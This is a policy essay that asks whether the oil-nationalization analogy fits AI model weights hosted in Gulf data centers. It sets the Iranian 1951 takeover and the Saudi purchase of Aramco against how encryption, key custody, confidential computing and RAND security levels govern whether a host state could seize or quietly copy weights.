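# Where the Oil-Nationalization Analogy Breaks Down for AI Model Weights Hosted Abroad

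## What is the analogy, and what is being hosted abroad?

The oil-nationalization analogy compares American AI data centers abroad to the wells, pipelines and refineries that Western companies built in foreign countries during the twentieth century. Some of those countries later nationalized the oil property, meaning that the state openly transferred it to itself by law or decree. Iran in 1951 is the usual example. American companies are now building, renting or planning data centers abroad, above all in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. By analogy, the host governments might take the data centers too, along with the AI models inside. Whether that follows depends largely on what is inside a data center and who owns it.

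### Weights, copies and owners

A trained AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts those numbers on thousands of chips until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the finished weights and enough chips can run the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was the first American export rule to control weights. According to a summary on the legal-news site JD Supra, it covered the "parameters" of closed models that had taken 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations to train. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights and sells only the use of them. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so a government has no need to seize them.

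Weights are sent abroad for inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers. A model writes its answer one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and for each piece the chips have to run a calculation through the weights. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which would take more than thirteen minutes to send over a ten-gigabit-per-second line. That is too slow to repeat for every word, so the weights are kept in memory attached to the chips. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one word, but which ones they use changes from word to word, so the whole set has to be at hand. A busy data center holds many copies, one for each group of machines that serves the model.

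Customers don't have to be in the same country as the weights. A bank in Dubai can query a model in Virginia, and only the question and the answer cross the border. A company can therefore sell access to a model in a country without the weights ever entering it. The weights count as hosted there only once a copy is stored or run in a data center on that country's territory.

Several parties can have a stake in such a copy. The developer trained the model and owns the weights, and the operator runs the data center. The building and the chips may each belong to another company. This is ordinary even inside the United States. At a site under construction in New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. In the UAE, Microsoft (2025) describes using chips in its own data centers to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the operator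 and the developers are different American firms.

The large campus planned in Abu Dhabi also involves a local company. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) names G42, an Emirati AI company, as the builder and several American companies as partners in running the site. The two governments reserved its computing power for American hyperscalers (the giant cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, and Microsoft has invested $1.5 billion in its equity. Oil companies in the concession era generally owned their derricks, so a government that wanted them had to take them. In Abu Dhabi, a company controlled by a member of the ruling family is already putting up the building, so there is less to nationalize.

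### What stands in the Gulf

*If Compute is the New Oil*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists cheap, abundant energy and accommodating regulators among the region's attractions, at a time when permits and grid connections are delaying construction in the United States. Nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE, according to the Commerce Department, and servers respond faster to users nearby. Some customers in government, finance and health care also want their data processed inside the country.

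President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled the planned Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025. It would cover ten square miles and have five gigawatts of capacity, more than any other AI site outside the United States. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) estimates that at full load the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt, $30 billion cluster with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners.

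Much less of the planned campus exists. Construction of the first phase began in 2025, and in late October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that the first 200 megawatts, 4 percent of the plan, were still expected before the end of the year. The design of the rest is uncertain. In September, The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that officials were rethinking the project after Iranian strikes on data centers in the region. The first phase would go ahead with some extra protection, and the remainder would probably become a network of sites across the country, some of them underground. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned. If the sources are right, the single large campus that invites comparison with an oil field may never be built.

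The computing capacity already running in the UAE is older and more scattered. By November 2025 Microsoft had chips there equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100 processors, and licences to bring in the equivalent of 60,400 more. It expects its spending in the country from 2023 to 2029 to total $15.2 billion. Amazon has data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, but the war disrupted its cloud services in the region, and they had not fully recovered by September. G42 had received only a "first batch" of advanced chips, of undisclosed size, before July 2026, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

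Saudi Arabia is further behind its own announcements. Its national AI company, Humain, had announced 600,000 chips over three years. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors for G42 and Humain, which Just Security estimates is enough to fill a 100-megawatt data center in each country. Humain received at least some of them that December, and some government services reportedly use them. On a prominent Saudi podcast in May 2026, its executives offered ambitious plans but few specifics, and drew some mockery online. By then, Saudi officials had begun to talk more about applying AI than about training new models. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) puts the regional pipeline at $153 billion, but most of that has not been built.

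### What Washington allows

Before July 2026, American companies needed a license for every sale of advanced AI chips to the UAE, and the Commerce Department attached security and reporting conditions to the large sales it approved. On July 10, a new rule moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a favored export category that also includes longstanding NATO allies. Just Security described the change as lifting restrictions on advanced chips, and many readers will have taken this to mean that chip licensing for the UAE was over.

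The text of the rule is narrower. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps the licence requirement for the country but exempts a list of recipients. The list includes Emirati government agencies (but not state-owned corporations), G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not on the list. Other firms can apply, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) likewise describes access to AI chips as limited to approved entities.

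Just Security's concern still applies to the firms on the list. The conditions that the department used to write into licences disappear along with the licences, and the American government has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf to protect weights from theft. The exemption for G42 and Core42 ends on April 6, 2027, unless the department gives notice otherwise. By then both are supposed to have become American companies, and Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. If that happens, a government that seized the campus would be taking it from foreign shareholders, and the oil precedent would fit the campus better than it does now.

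A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. That closes part of the gap Just Security criticized in July. The same rule deleted the export classification for model weights. This changed little in practice, because the department had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework containing that classification. But Washington now has detailed controls for the chips in a Gulf data center and no dedicated export classification for the weights that run on them.

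On November 20, Trump said he would put a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad (The Express Tribune, *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad*, 2026). He had not yet told his own officials, according to Mollman's *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (2026), and he did not say how the tax would work, whom it would hit or when it would start. He singled out a project in Finland. The tax may never take effect, but the home state (the developer's own government) could end the hosting of American models in the Gulf well before any host state considered seizing one.

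### Are closed frontier weights already there?

Closed weights are almost certainly being hosted abroad. OpenAI sells a service called inference residency in the UAE. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* explains that, for eligible business and education customers, the chips that run the model on the customer's material are inside the country. Those chips need the weights to run the model, so a copy must be there too. The only model on offer was GPT-5.2, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. GPT-5.2 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, so whether it counts as a frontier model depends on how strictly the term is defined.

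Microsoft said in 2025 that it uses its chips in the UAE to "provide access" to OpenAI and Anthropic models, but it did not specify which weights it stores there. The wording matters because, according to the documentation for Microsoft's cloud service, a "global" deployment keeps the customer's stored data in the chosen part of the world, but the company may process a request in any region where it has deployed the model. Microsoft also planned to offer Emirati customers in-country processing for its Copilot assistant during 2026, which would require at least one model's weights to be in the country.

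It is not publicly known whether Anthropic's weights are in the Gulf, or whether any developer keeps its most capable model there. A promise about where a model runs also doesn't reveal how many copies of the weights exist, how well the company has encrypted them, or who holds the keys. Even less is publicly known about Saudi Arabia.

### Two claims about compute and oil

Many people compare compute, meaning the chips and infrastructure that power AI, with oil, usually to emphasize its importance. The prologue to the State Department's Pax Silica Declaration, an initiative on AI and supply chains that Qatar and the UAE have both signed, says that the twentieth century ran on oil and steel and that "the 21st century runs on compute and the minerals that feed it." CSIS also makes the comparison, on the grounds that oil and compute both require huge upfront investment, attract export controls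 and deliberate disruption, and supply armies as well as civilian economies. But CSIS notes that an old-style embargo is harder to impose on compute, because it depends on chips, software, energy and data centers all at once and so can't be captured at one geographic point.

CSIS then discusses the dangers of missile strikes, cut cables, chips leaking to China and the loss of American influence over standards, but not seizure by the host government. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents a third idea, that AI services could become an Emirati export.

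How badly a state wants an asset doesn't determine how much it would gain by seizing it, so a claim about seizure needs its own support. A landing station for an undersea cable is strategic by anyone's standard, but a government that seizes one holds the end of a line that carries no incoming data once the other end stops transmitting.

The seizure analogy, set out as an argument, goes like this:

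1. Host states let foreign companies build oil installations and took them once they stood.
2. AI campuses resemble those installations in the ways that made them tempting: they are costly, they cannot be moved, and they matter strategically.
3. So a host state may take an AI campus, and the weights with it.
4. Oil companies and their governments fought back with lawsuits, boycotts and the withdrawal of foreign staff and equipment. Developers will be able to do the same.

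The second step describes the campus fairly. Its first phase puts thirty billion dollars into a foreign country, and under what political scientists call the obsolescing bargain, an investor's leverage shrinks once such money is sunk. The first problem is the phrase "and the weights with it" in the third step. The campus is fixed to the ground, but the weights are a file, and the developer has the original at home. The fourth step holds only if losing control of a file is enough like losing an oil field for the old remedies to work.

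Five features of oil carry the weight of those last two steps:

- Possession. Troops who occupied an oil field had the oil. A government that occupies a data center may have the weights, or it may have a hall full of encrypted disks.
- Repair. A state can hand a field back, or pay for it. It is less clear what handing back a file would mean if someone has copied it.
- Lasting value. Oil keeps in the ground for as long as anyone cares to leave it there, while developers replace their models within months.
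- Saleable output. Crude had to leave by tanker, where other companies could see it, refuse it or sue over it. A model's answers leave by cable, and the host may want them for its own use anyway.
- Foreign inputs. The new owners of an oil field still needed technicians, ships and spare parts from abroad. The new owner of a set of weights needs chips, and would be holding a building full of them.

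## What happened when states took foreign oil fields?

In 1951 Iran took its oil industry from a British company, and within four years foreign companies were running it again. Iran may be the usual example of nationalization, but it was not typical. In the Gulf monarchies, where the AI campuses are being built, governments mostly bought out the foreign companies in the 1970s, by negotiation and in stages. Saudi Arabia's purchase of Aramco, then the world's biggest oil producer, is the clearest example.

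### Iran takes over

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company (AIOC), which became British Petroleum in 1954, held a concession, a contract giving it the right to extract and sell oil in southwestern Iran until 1993. The British government had controlled the company since 1914, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company*. By 1950 AIOC was producing about 700,000 barrels a day, and Time described its refinery at Abadan as the world's largest.

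Iranian critics argued that the oil in the ground belonged to Iran, and they resented how little the country got for it. From 1933 through 1948, the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company (AIOC) made £115 million in net profits and paid £118 million in British taxes, while Iran received £69 million (Painter and Brew, *The Oil Issue in Iran*, 2023). In 1949 AIOC offered to raise its payments but ignored most of Iran's other demands, and the Majlis, the Iranian parliament, never ratified the deal. A state that hosts AI data centers doesn't have this grievance, because it can't claim an American company's weights as its own the way Iran could claim its oil.

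The nationalization law of March 20, 1951 is a single sentence that hands the whole industry to the government. A second law that spring set out how to carry this out, and both texts are in the Iranian Embassy's *Some Documents on the Nationalization of the Oil Industry in Iran*. It required the government to remove AIOC from control at once. If the company used its claim for compensation to delay the handover, the government could deposit up to 25 percent of current income, after production costs, in a bank as security. Existing customers could go on buying the same quantities at world prices. Students would go abroad every year to train as replacements for the foreign technicians. The law contains nothing about tankers.

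Mohammad Mosaddegh, who had led the campaign, became prime minister, and a new National Iranian Oil Company took over the business. The British took several months to leave. On August 22 the British cabinet banned exports of sugar, steel and other goods to Iran and blocked its hard-currency accounts in British banks. The cabinet also ordered all British personnel out of the oil fields and all but about 300 out of Abadan, according to Wikiwand's *Abadan Crisis*. In September AIOC withdrew its technicians and shut down the refinery, according to Limbert's *The Oil Nationalization Crisis of 1951–53*. The last British oil workers left in early October, according to Norouzi's *First Full Statement On Situation In Iran* (2025). Iran now had the wells, pipelines and refinery but almost no buyers for its oil.

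### The boycott

The large oil companies refused to buy Iranian oil. Howard Page, an Exxon executive, later told American senators that this was not a boycott, since Exxon hadn't been buying Iranian oil before and had no reason to start. The US Senate report *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East* (1975) accepts this as substantially correct but adds that a company with concessions elsewhere would not want to help a government that had just canceled one. AIOC also threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil.

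Smaller companies could not fill the gap because they didn't have enough tankers. The Senate report quotes Secretary of State Dean Acheson as saying in October 1952 that only AIOC and the major companies had enough to move Iranian oil in large volumes. In the first year after nationalization, Iran's only foreign sale was 300 barrels to an Italian merchant ship, according to the Iranian Embassy in Kuwait (2025).

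Iran's oil production nearly stopped, and its neighbors increased theirs by more than Iran lost. The figures below are in millions of long tons of crude oil. Iran's 1951 figure covers only AIOC, and its 1952 and 1953 figures are estimates.

| | 1950 | 1951 | 1952 | 1953 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 31.8 | 16.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Saudi Arabia | 26.2 | 36.6 | 39.9 | 40.9 |
| Kuwait | 17.0 | 27.8 | 37.0 | 42.5 |
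| Iraq | 6.5 | 8.5 | 18.6 | 27.7 |

By 1952 the three neighbors were producing about 46 million tons a year more than in 1950, while Iran was producing about 30 million less, so customers could do without Iranian oil. Some of the neighbors' growth would have come anyway, since Kuwait's output had already risen by 40 percent in 1950, before the crisis.

AIOC had lost its largest field, but it needed Iran less than the Iranians might have hoped because it still had other oil to sell and buyers for it. It shared Kuwait's output with the American company Gulf and owned nearly a quarter of the company that produced Iraq's oil. Exxon had signed a contract in 1947 to buy large volumes from AIOC for twenty years, starting in 1952, and the contract let AIOC supply the oil from either Iran or Kuwait.

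The lack of buyers would have been enough to shut down Iran's Abadan refinery, even with all the engineers it needed, because a refinery with no ships to take its products has to stop once its storage tanks are full. The production figures therefore can't show whether Iranians were able to run the industry. Iran did have trouble finding engineers. According to Wikiwand, six countries, including the United States and West Germany, refused to make technicians available, and only Italy agreed. But *The Mosaddeq Challenge* (Brew 2022) calls Iranian incapacity a "myth" that obscured how the companies were using their power over the market.

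### The coup and the settlement

The boycott did not return the fields to AIOC. Mosaddegh stayed in office for almost two years after the British left, and historians disagree about how much longer Iran could have held out. Limbert writes that by 1953 the government could no longer pay its bills or meet its payrolls. This is plausible, since Time's *Iran* estimates that AIOC's royalties had long made up at least a sixth to a fifth of state revenue. But Mosaddegh was also trying to build an economy that didn't depend on oil, and Brew's *Petroleum and Progress in Iran* (2022) suggests he may have been succeeding.

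The United States and Britain cut Iran's nationalization short by backing a coup. In April 1953 the CIA gave its Tehran station a million dollars to help bring down Mosaddegh's government. The first attempt failed in mid-August, when Mosaddegh's side arrested the colonel who came to deliver the shah's decree dismissing Mosaddegh. The shah fled to Baghdad and then Rome. A second attempt a few days later succeeded, and General Fazlollah Zahedi became prime minister. Brew attributes the coup to American fears that Iran would collapse, fall to its communists and endanger Western control of Middle Eastern oil. Manara Magazine's *Oil Crisis in Iran by Ervand Abrahamian* (2022) treats the oil dispute itself as central. On either account, bringing the foreign companies back required a change of government.

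Even after the coup, Iran did not repeal the nationalization law. On August 27, about a week later, American officials noted that both Zahedi and the shah would resist any attempt to undo it, according to The Mossadegh Project's *Divvying Up the Loot*. So Washington and London publicly accepted nationalization, on the private condition that Iran would not insist on enforcing it. A consortium of eight foreign companies got to use the installations in southern Iran. AIOC held 40 percent, five American companies together held another 40, Shell held 14 and a French company held 6.

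Iran and Britain had argued about compensation since 1951. Iran was willing to pay for the assets of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company (AIOC). Britain wanted either a new concession or payment for the oil AIOC would have extracted until 1990, a far larger sum. In March 1954 AIOC's chairman, Sir William Fraser, was still asking Iran for 110 million tons of free oil over twenty years, worth about $1.46 billion. The U.S. State Department (1954) called this "utterly unrealistic."

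The final terms were much milder. *The Ambassador in Iran (Henderson) to the Department of State* (Henderson, 1954), a secret telegram, reproduces them. After both sides offset their claims, Iran owed AIOC £76 million, less a £51 million credit for what it would have earned if the 1949 agreement had come into force. Iran would pay the remaining £25 million in ten equal annual installments, without interest, starting in 1957. AIOC could collect the money by paying less tax in Iran.

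AIOC recovered much more from its competitors. The other members of the consortium agreed to pay it £214 million over time for their 60 percent, a minister told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1954). At that price, the 40 percent AIOC kept was worth about £143 million. The company said it had not claimed lost future profits from Iran because it would still have a share in the business, according to The Mossadegh Project's *Agreement Reached with AIOC* (2019). Its shares rose from £5 in October 1951, just after the British left Abadan, to a record £18 on November 1, 1954.

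Iran fared worse. Limbert notes that in the summer of 1951 the British envoy Richard Stokes offered Mosaddegh a new concession on better terms than Iran accepted in 1954. Painter and Brew judge that the reversal confirmed Western companies' dominance over oil and other resources in poorer countries for the next twenty years.

### Saudi Arabia buys Aramco

By the end of those twenty years, the balance of power had shifted toward the producing countries. Standard Oil of California had obtained its Saudi concession in 1933 in exchange for a loan of $170,327.50, according to Time's *OIL*. It later brought in Texaco, Exxon and Mobil as co-owners of what became the Arabian American Oil Company, or Aramco. In 1972 Aramco produced 5.7 million barrels a day, about eight times what AIOC produced in 1950, and Saudi Arabia led the world in oil exports, according to Aramco's *Review of Operations by the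 Arabian American Oil Company*.

The Saudi government bought into the company instead of passing a law like Iran's. Its oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, asked to buy half. The Americans offered 20 percent, and the two sides settled on 25 percent, eventually rising to 51, according to Arab News. The government acquired the first 25 percent in January 1973.

The Arab-Israeli war that October upset the planned timetable. The Saudi share rose to 60 percent in 1974, according to The Origin Archive's *Saudi Aramco Transformation*, and then to 100 percent in 1980. Saudi Aramco's *1980s*, part of the company's own history, states that the last purchase took financial effect retroactively from 1976. The American companies gave up all control on March 9, 1980, according to Wald's *Four decades that changed a company and a country* (2018). Aramco remained registered in the United States until November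 1988, when it became the Saudi Arabian Oil Company, or Saudi Aramco.

Aramco's four owners knew throughout the negotiations that the Saudi government could take the company if they refused to sell. In May 1973, four months after the first purchase, King Faisal threatened to nationalize Aramco if the United States did not change its policy toward Israel, according to JTA's *Testimony Shows Aramco Officials Carried out Faisal's Order* (1974). The owners responded with a six-month campaign in the United States to reduce support for Israel. Their wells and pipelines were already in the ground, which put them in the position that the obsolescing bargain describes.

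The price apparently reflected this. The Origin Archive, an unsigned website, puts compensation at "updated net book value," which is roughly what the plant had cost, less wear and tear, adjusted for later price rises. That would leave out the profits the owners could have expected from the rest of a sixty-year concession. The companies went on providing technical help and buying much of the oil, so they still had a supply after losing the field.

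### How the two cases differ on the five features

Iran took over its oil fields openly, with a public vote in parliament, and the owner's staff were gone by October. The Saudi purchase was just as public, but the old owners shared the company with the new one for seven years, and their staff kept working there. So an oil nationalization did not always shut the owner out. In both countries, though, the owner knew that a taking had happened, and the host and the former owner could not each hold all of the same oil field at once.

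Iran's taking was also reversible in practice. The consortium moved into the installations AIOC had left three years earlier, and British tankers were loading at Abadan again by November 1954. Saudi Arabia never gave anything back, and the American companies settled for money and continued access to the oil. Both settlements were possible because the two sides could agree on what had changed hands, even when they were far apart on what it was worth.

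Neither country's oil fields lost much value with time. The oil that Iran didn't pump in 1952 was still there in 1954, which is why seven other companies were willing to pay £214 million for a share of it. Saudi Arabia could spread its purchase over seven years without worrying that the fields would be obsolete by the end. Decades later, the encyclopedia entry *Saudi Arabian Oil Company* still put Saudi Aramco's recoverable reserves at 260 billion barrels, enough for about 120 years at the 1972 production rate.

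Iran and Saudi Arabia differed most in their ability to sell their oil. Both depended on foreign buyers, but in 1951 Iran's buyers could turn to Kuwait, Iraq and Saudi Arabia. By 1973 Saudi Arabia was the largest exporter, and its neighbors together could not have replaced its oil within a year or two. A boycott would have hurt the boycotters badly, and the four companies best placed to organize one had agreed to the sale. The Iranian boycott is therefore better evidence about markets where other producers have plenty of oil to spare than about nationalized oil in general.

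Iran needed foreign engineers, tankers and customers within a few months, while the companies that controlled most of them were working against it. Its plan to send students abroad would have taken years to produce an engineer. Saudi Arabia had years to develop local suppliers and staff. Aramco reported that by 1973 Saudi firms were overhauling equipment and moving drilling rigs, and local contractors were supplying 75 percent of its light vehicles, up from 39 percent in 1971. In 1980 the company started a professional training program that at first included some expatriates but soon took only Saudis. Oil states could replace foreign expertise, but it took them a decade or more and went far more smoothly with the former owners' help.

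## Does taking the building give the host state the weights?

A government that takes control of a data center gets the chips, disks and cooling plant, just as Iran got the refinery at Abadan by taking control of the site. Whether it also gets a model it can run depends mostly on where the developer keeps the encryption keys and how long the government has had access to the hardware. A government that wants only the weights may not need to seize anything, because it can try to copy them while the data center keeps running.

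### One oil field, many copies

After October 1951 the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company could not pump oil from its Iranian fields. By contrast, if someone copies a developer's weights abroad, the developer still has its own copy and can keep serving its customers. It is no longer the only company able to run the model, but that loss is harder to see. If the new holder keeps quiet about the copy and uses it only for its own purposes, the developer's sales may not change.

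Weights are also easy to move, whereas Iran could not find the tankers to carry its oil. Developers of closed models rarely publish their size, but Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the largest closed models are probably of the same order of magnitude. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, put the largest models of the time at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive and can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about 19 minutes.

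A terabyte is still hard to take unnoticed. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, calls weights "uniquely defensible" for this reason. An engineer can remember an idea for a better training method and take it elsewhere, but nobody can memorize a trillion numbers. The size of the weights helps protect them from hackers and dishonest employees, but it helps less against a host state, which can control the cables leaving the site and decide whose bags the guards search.

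The contrast with oil applies only to the weights. Only one party can control the building and the chips at a time, as with a derrick, so a developer that loses them can no longer serve customers from that site.

### Keeping the key at home

A developer can encrypt the weights before sending them abroad and keep the key, a short secret number, on a system in its own country. Without the key, the file on the disks in Abu Dhabi is useless, and no government has the computing power to guess a modern key. Control of the keys is called key custody, and a careless developer can easily mishandle it. *Silicon Statecraft* (2025), a War on the Rocks article on the Gulf deals, warns that "sloppy key management" can cause a developer to lose control of its best models.

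Encryption alone isn't enough to protect the weights, because the model has to do arithmetic on the unencrypted numbers to produce each answer. Cryptographers have ways to calculate with encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider these methods too immature for models of this size. So running the model in the Gulf requires having readable weights somewhere in the Gulf.

Confidential computing, a set of features in modern chips, shrinks that "somewhere" to a protected region inside the machine. In one common design it works roughly like this:

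1. A machine in the data center starts up, and its hardware takes a fingerprint of the software it loads.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a secret of its own and sends the result, called an attestation, to the system that holds the key.
3. That system compares the fingerprint with the software the developer has approved. If they match, it releases the key to the protected region and to nothing else.
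4. The protected region decrypts the weights and runs the model. The machine's own operating system cannot read that memory, and the usual debugging tools do not work there.

An operator who installs altered software that copies the weights will produce the wrong fingerprint and get no key. But anyone who extracted the hardware's signing secret could forge the fingerprint, so the company providing the machines has to guarantee that nobody has.

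The developer can also limit how fast data leaves the site. At one megabit per second, a file the size of K3 would take about 130 days to send instead of 19 minutes. Text answers are small, so a tight limit could work at a site with little traffic. But the limit has to leave room for all the real answers, so it would have to be looser at a busy site, and the Gulf campuses are meant to be very busy.

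A more ambitious idea is to build hardware solely to protect weights. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, describe a "secure weight module," a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the computing on them inside. It would have no operating system and would accept only a few commands, such as a request for an answer. Nobody has built one for a large model, and the researchers expect a production version to be several years away.

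The three largest American cloud companies already sell versions of confidential computing. But *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that most inference runs without it, partly because it slows responses by roughly 10 to 20 percent. Whether OpenAI uses it for the model it runs in the UAE is not public.

A developer that wants the strongest protection still has to decide where to keep the key. For models that need the highest security, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which the key never leaves the protected hardware that generates it. This stops the operator's employees, and even the developer's own, from leaking the key, but it also means the key is in the building when the police arrive. Keeping the key in Virginia puts it out of their reach, but then the data center cannot restart after a power cut unless whoever holds the key there cooperates. A host state that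 wants AI services to survive a severed cable or a quarrel with Washington has good reason to object to this arrangement, even if it has no wish to steal the model.

### A raid, an order and a quiet copy

If police enter a data center and order everyone out, the developer will know within minutes, because its staff will call or its connections will drop, and it can stop releasing the keys that decrypt the weights. The memory attached to the chips holds the readable weights only while the power is on. If the machines go down, that copy is lost, and after a restart they can't decrypt the copy on disk without a key from the developer. On a well-built site, the host state ends up with expensive machines, which it may find a use for, and disks it can't read, but it does not have the model.

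On a poorly secured site, the same raid could give the host state the weights. It would only need to find an unencrypted backup on a forgotten server or a copy of the key in a local office. Even on a well-secured site, machines that are running when the police arrive hold readable weights in protected memory, and the host state now controls those machines. Whether it can extract the weights depends on how strong that protection is and whether the developer can clear the memory first.

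*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, lists 38 ways of stealing weights, including "armed break-in" and "military takeover."

A government can also order the operator, or the developer's local employees, to hand over a copy. It gets whatever those people can access. An administrator with access to unencrypted weights could comply the same day, while one who has only encrypted files can truthfully say he can't help. Denying local staff access therefore protects them as well as the weights. RAND recommends requiring several people to approve any sensitive operation on the weights, and if some of them live outside the country, a local order cannot compel them all.

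Cloud companies have given up some of this power. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that Amazon designed its Nitro system so that its own operators can't access customers' data on the machines, and that an outside firm has checked the design. They add that cloud services typically still have administrative controls that let someone shut down a service, duplicate it or change its security settings. An order to the operator would probably target those controls.

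If the law forbids the recipients to mention such an order, the developer may not hear about it and would have to detect it from the records of who did what on the machines. An article in War on the Rocks calls for logging every access to frontier weights in the Gulf and opening the logs to American auditors. That would make an order harder to hide, but the host could still issue one. In Abu Dhabi, the government may not need a formal order. The national security adviser controls G42, the company building the large campus, so a government request could look like an instruction from the owner. American companies are supposed to run the site, which offers some protection if they also control the administrative systems.

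Silent copying has no real parallel in the oil cases. The host state, or someone it tolerates, can spend months trying to compromise the machines or the staff while the data center serves customers as usual. If it succeeds, it gets a usable copy and keeps the data center, the foreign investment and its good relations with Washington. The developer may notice nothing, because its original is intact and no customer complains. The host can try again when the developer sends a newer model, whereas a raid gets it one version at most, after which the developer stops sending them.

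A state that mainly wants the weights should therefore prefer to copy them quietly. One that openly seizes a campus probably wants something else, such as the chips, control over a service its ministries rely on, or a show of independence. Observers guided by the Iranian precedent will watch for a nationalization law, but a state may steal weights without passing one.

Copying the weights secretly is harder than raiding the building in one respect, because the host has to get past active defenses while the developer is watching and can change them. A raid stops the developer from watching, but it also cuts off the supply of keys.

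### What a state can do with time

The defenses described above work best against an attacker who is in a hurry or far away, and a host state is neither. Gekker and colleagues write that current forms of confidential computing help somewhat but were not designed for a long campaign by a top-level attacker. Even the most advanced installations depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in a single one can expose the weights. Jain and colleagues point out that, for the sake of speed, today's AI chips control access to the weights in their memory but do not encrypt them there, so someone who got past the controls could read them. They propose scrambling how the weights are laid out in memory, which they present as a way to make theft harder rather than impossible.

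Long physical possession can weaken all of these defenses. The key may be in Virginia, but the developer has to release it whenever the model runs. The attestation depends on a secret inside a chip that is in the host's territory. A limit on outgoing data protects against theft over the network but doesn't stop anyone from carrying the machines out, and the guards who could stop them live under the host's laws. A government with long access to thousands of identical machines can keep trying to extract the weights even if it ruins some of the machines, and it needs to succeed only once because every copy of the weights is the same.

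If the developer has cut off the keys and the machines are powered off, a disk of properly encrypted weights is as unreadable after five years as on the first day. Time helps the host state most while the developer is still supplying keys, during the years when relations are good and business is normal. Much of the danger with weights therefore comes before relations break down, which is when the danger to oil investors peaked.

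Someone other than the host could also steal the weights, and a host that ignored the theft could do as much damage as one that stole them itself. Before the large Gulf deals of 2025, Yusuf Mahmood of RAND told Transformer, an AI news site, that developers should expect weights to be "significantly harder" to secure abroad. He and Konstantin Pilz, then at the Special Competitive Studies Project, were discussing theft by China of models trained overseas. Pilz noted that American intelligence agencies have less ability to prevent or investigate a theft on foreign soil.

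Engineers are working on hardware that would hold up better. One idea is an enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart discuss it for a different purpose in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), and they caution that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against such states will take 18 months to four years to develop. Three of the Gekker paper's authors work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells security services to AI companies and could profit if others take the paper's advice. They disclose this, and outside reviewers checked their recommendations with the conflict in mind.

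### What data centers can withstand

Most discussions of this subject use a scale that RAND introduced in 2024 after interviewing 32 experts. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a system at that level can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
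| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The gap between the last two rows is wide. A top state can mount more than a hundred standard operations a year. For SL5, RAND imagined an attack by up to about a thousand specialists working for years, with up to $1 billion to spend on a single target. It recommended confidential computing, where available, and hardware limits on outgoing data from SL4 upward.

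RAND mostly assumes that a foreign government would try to take the weights unnoticed. It warns that companies will find it significantly harder to protect them in countries whose intelligence services have a record of using state power within their own borders. A data center that meets RAND's SL4 security level in Virginia may not meet it in the Gulf, even with identical equipment.

In 2026 the leading developers had not reached SL4 even at home. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts their security at roughly SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders, not states. Anthropic has promised a similar level of protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to protect against criminals, corporate spies, employees and state programs that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques." A host government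 that goes after the weights in a particular building is a targeted attacker, so it falls outside that standard. Anthropic also said it expected to need a higher standard that would protect against theft by states.

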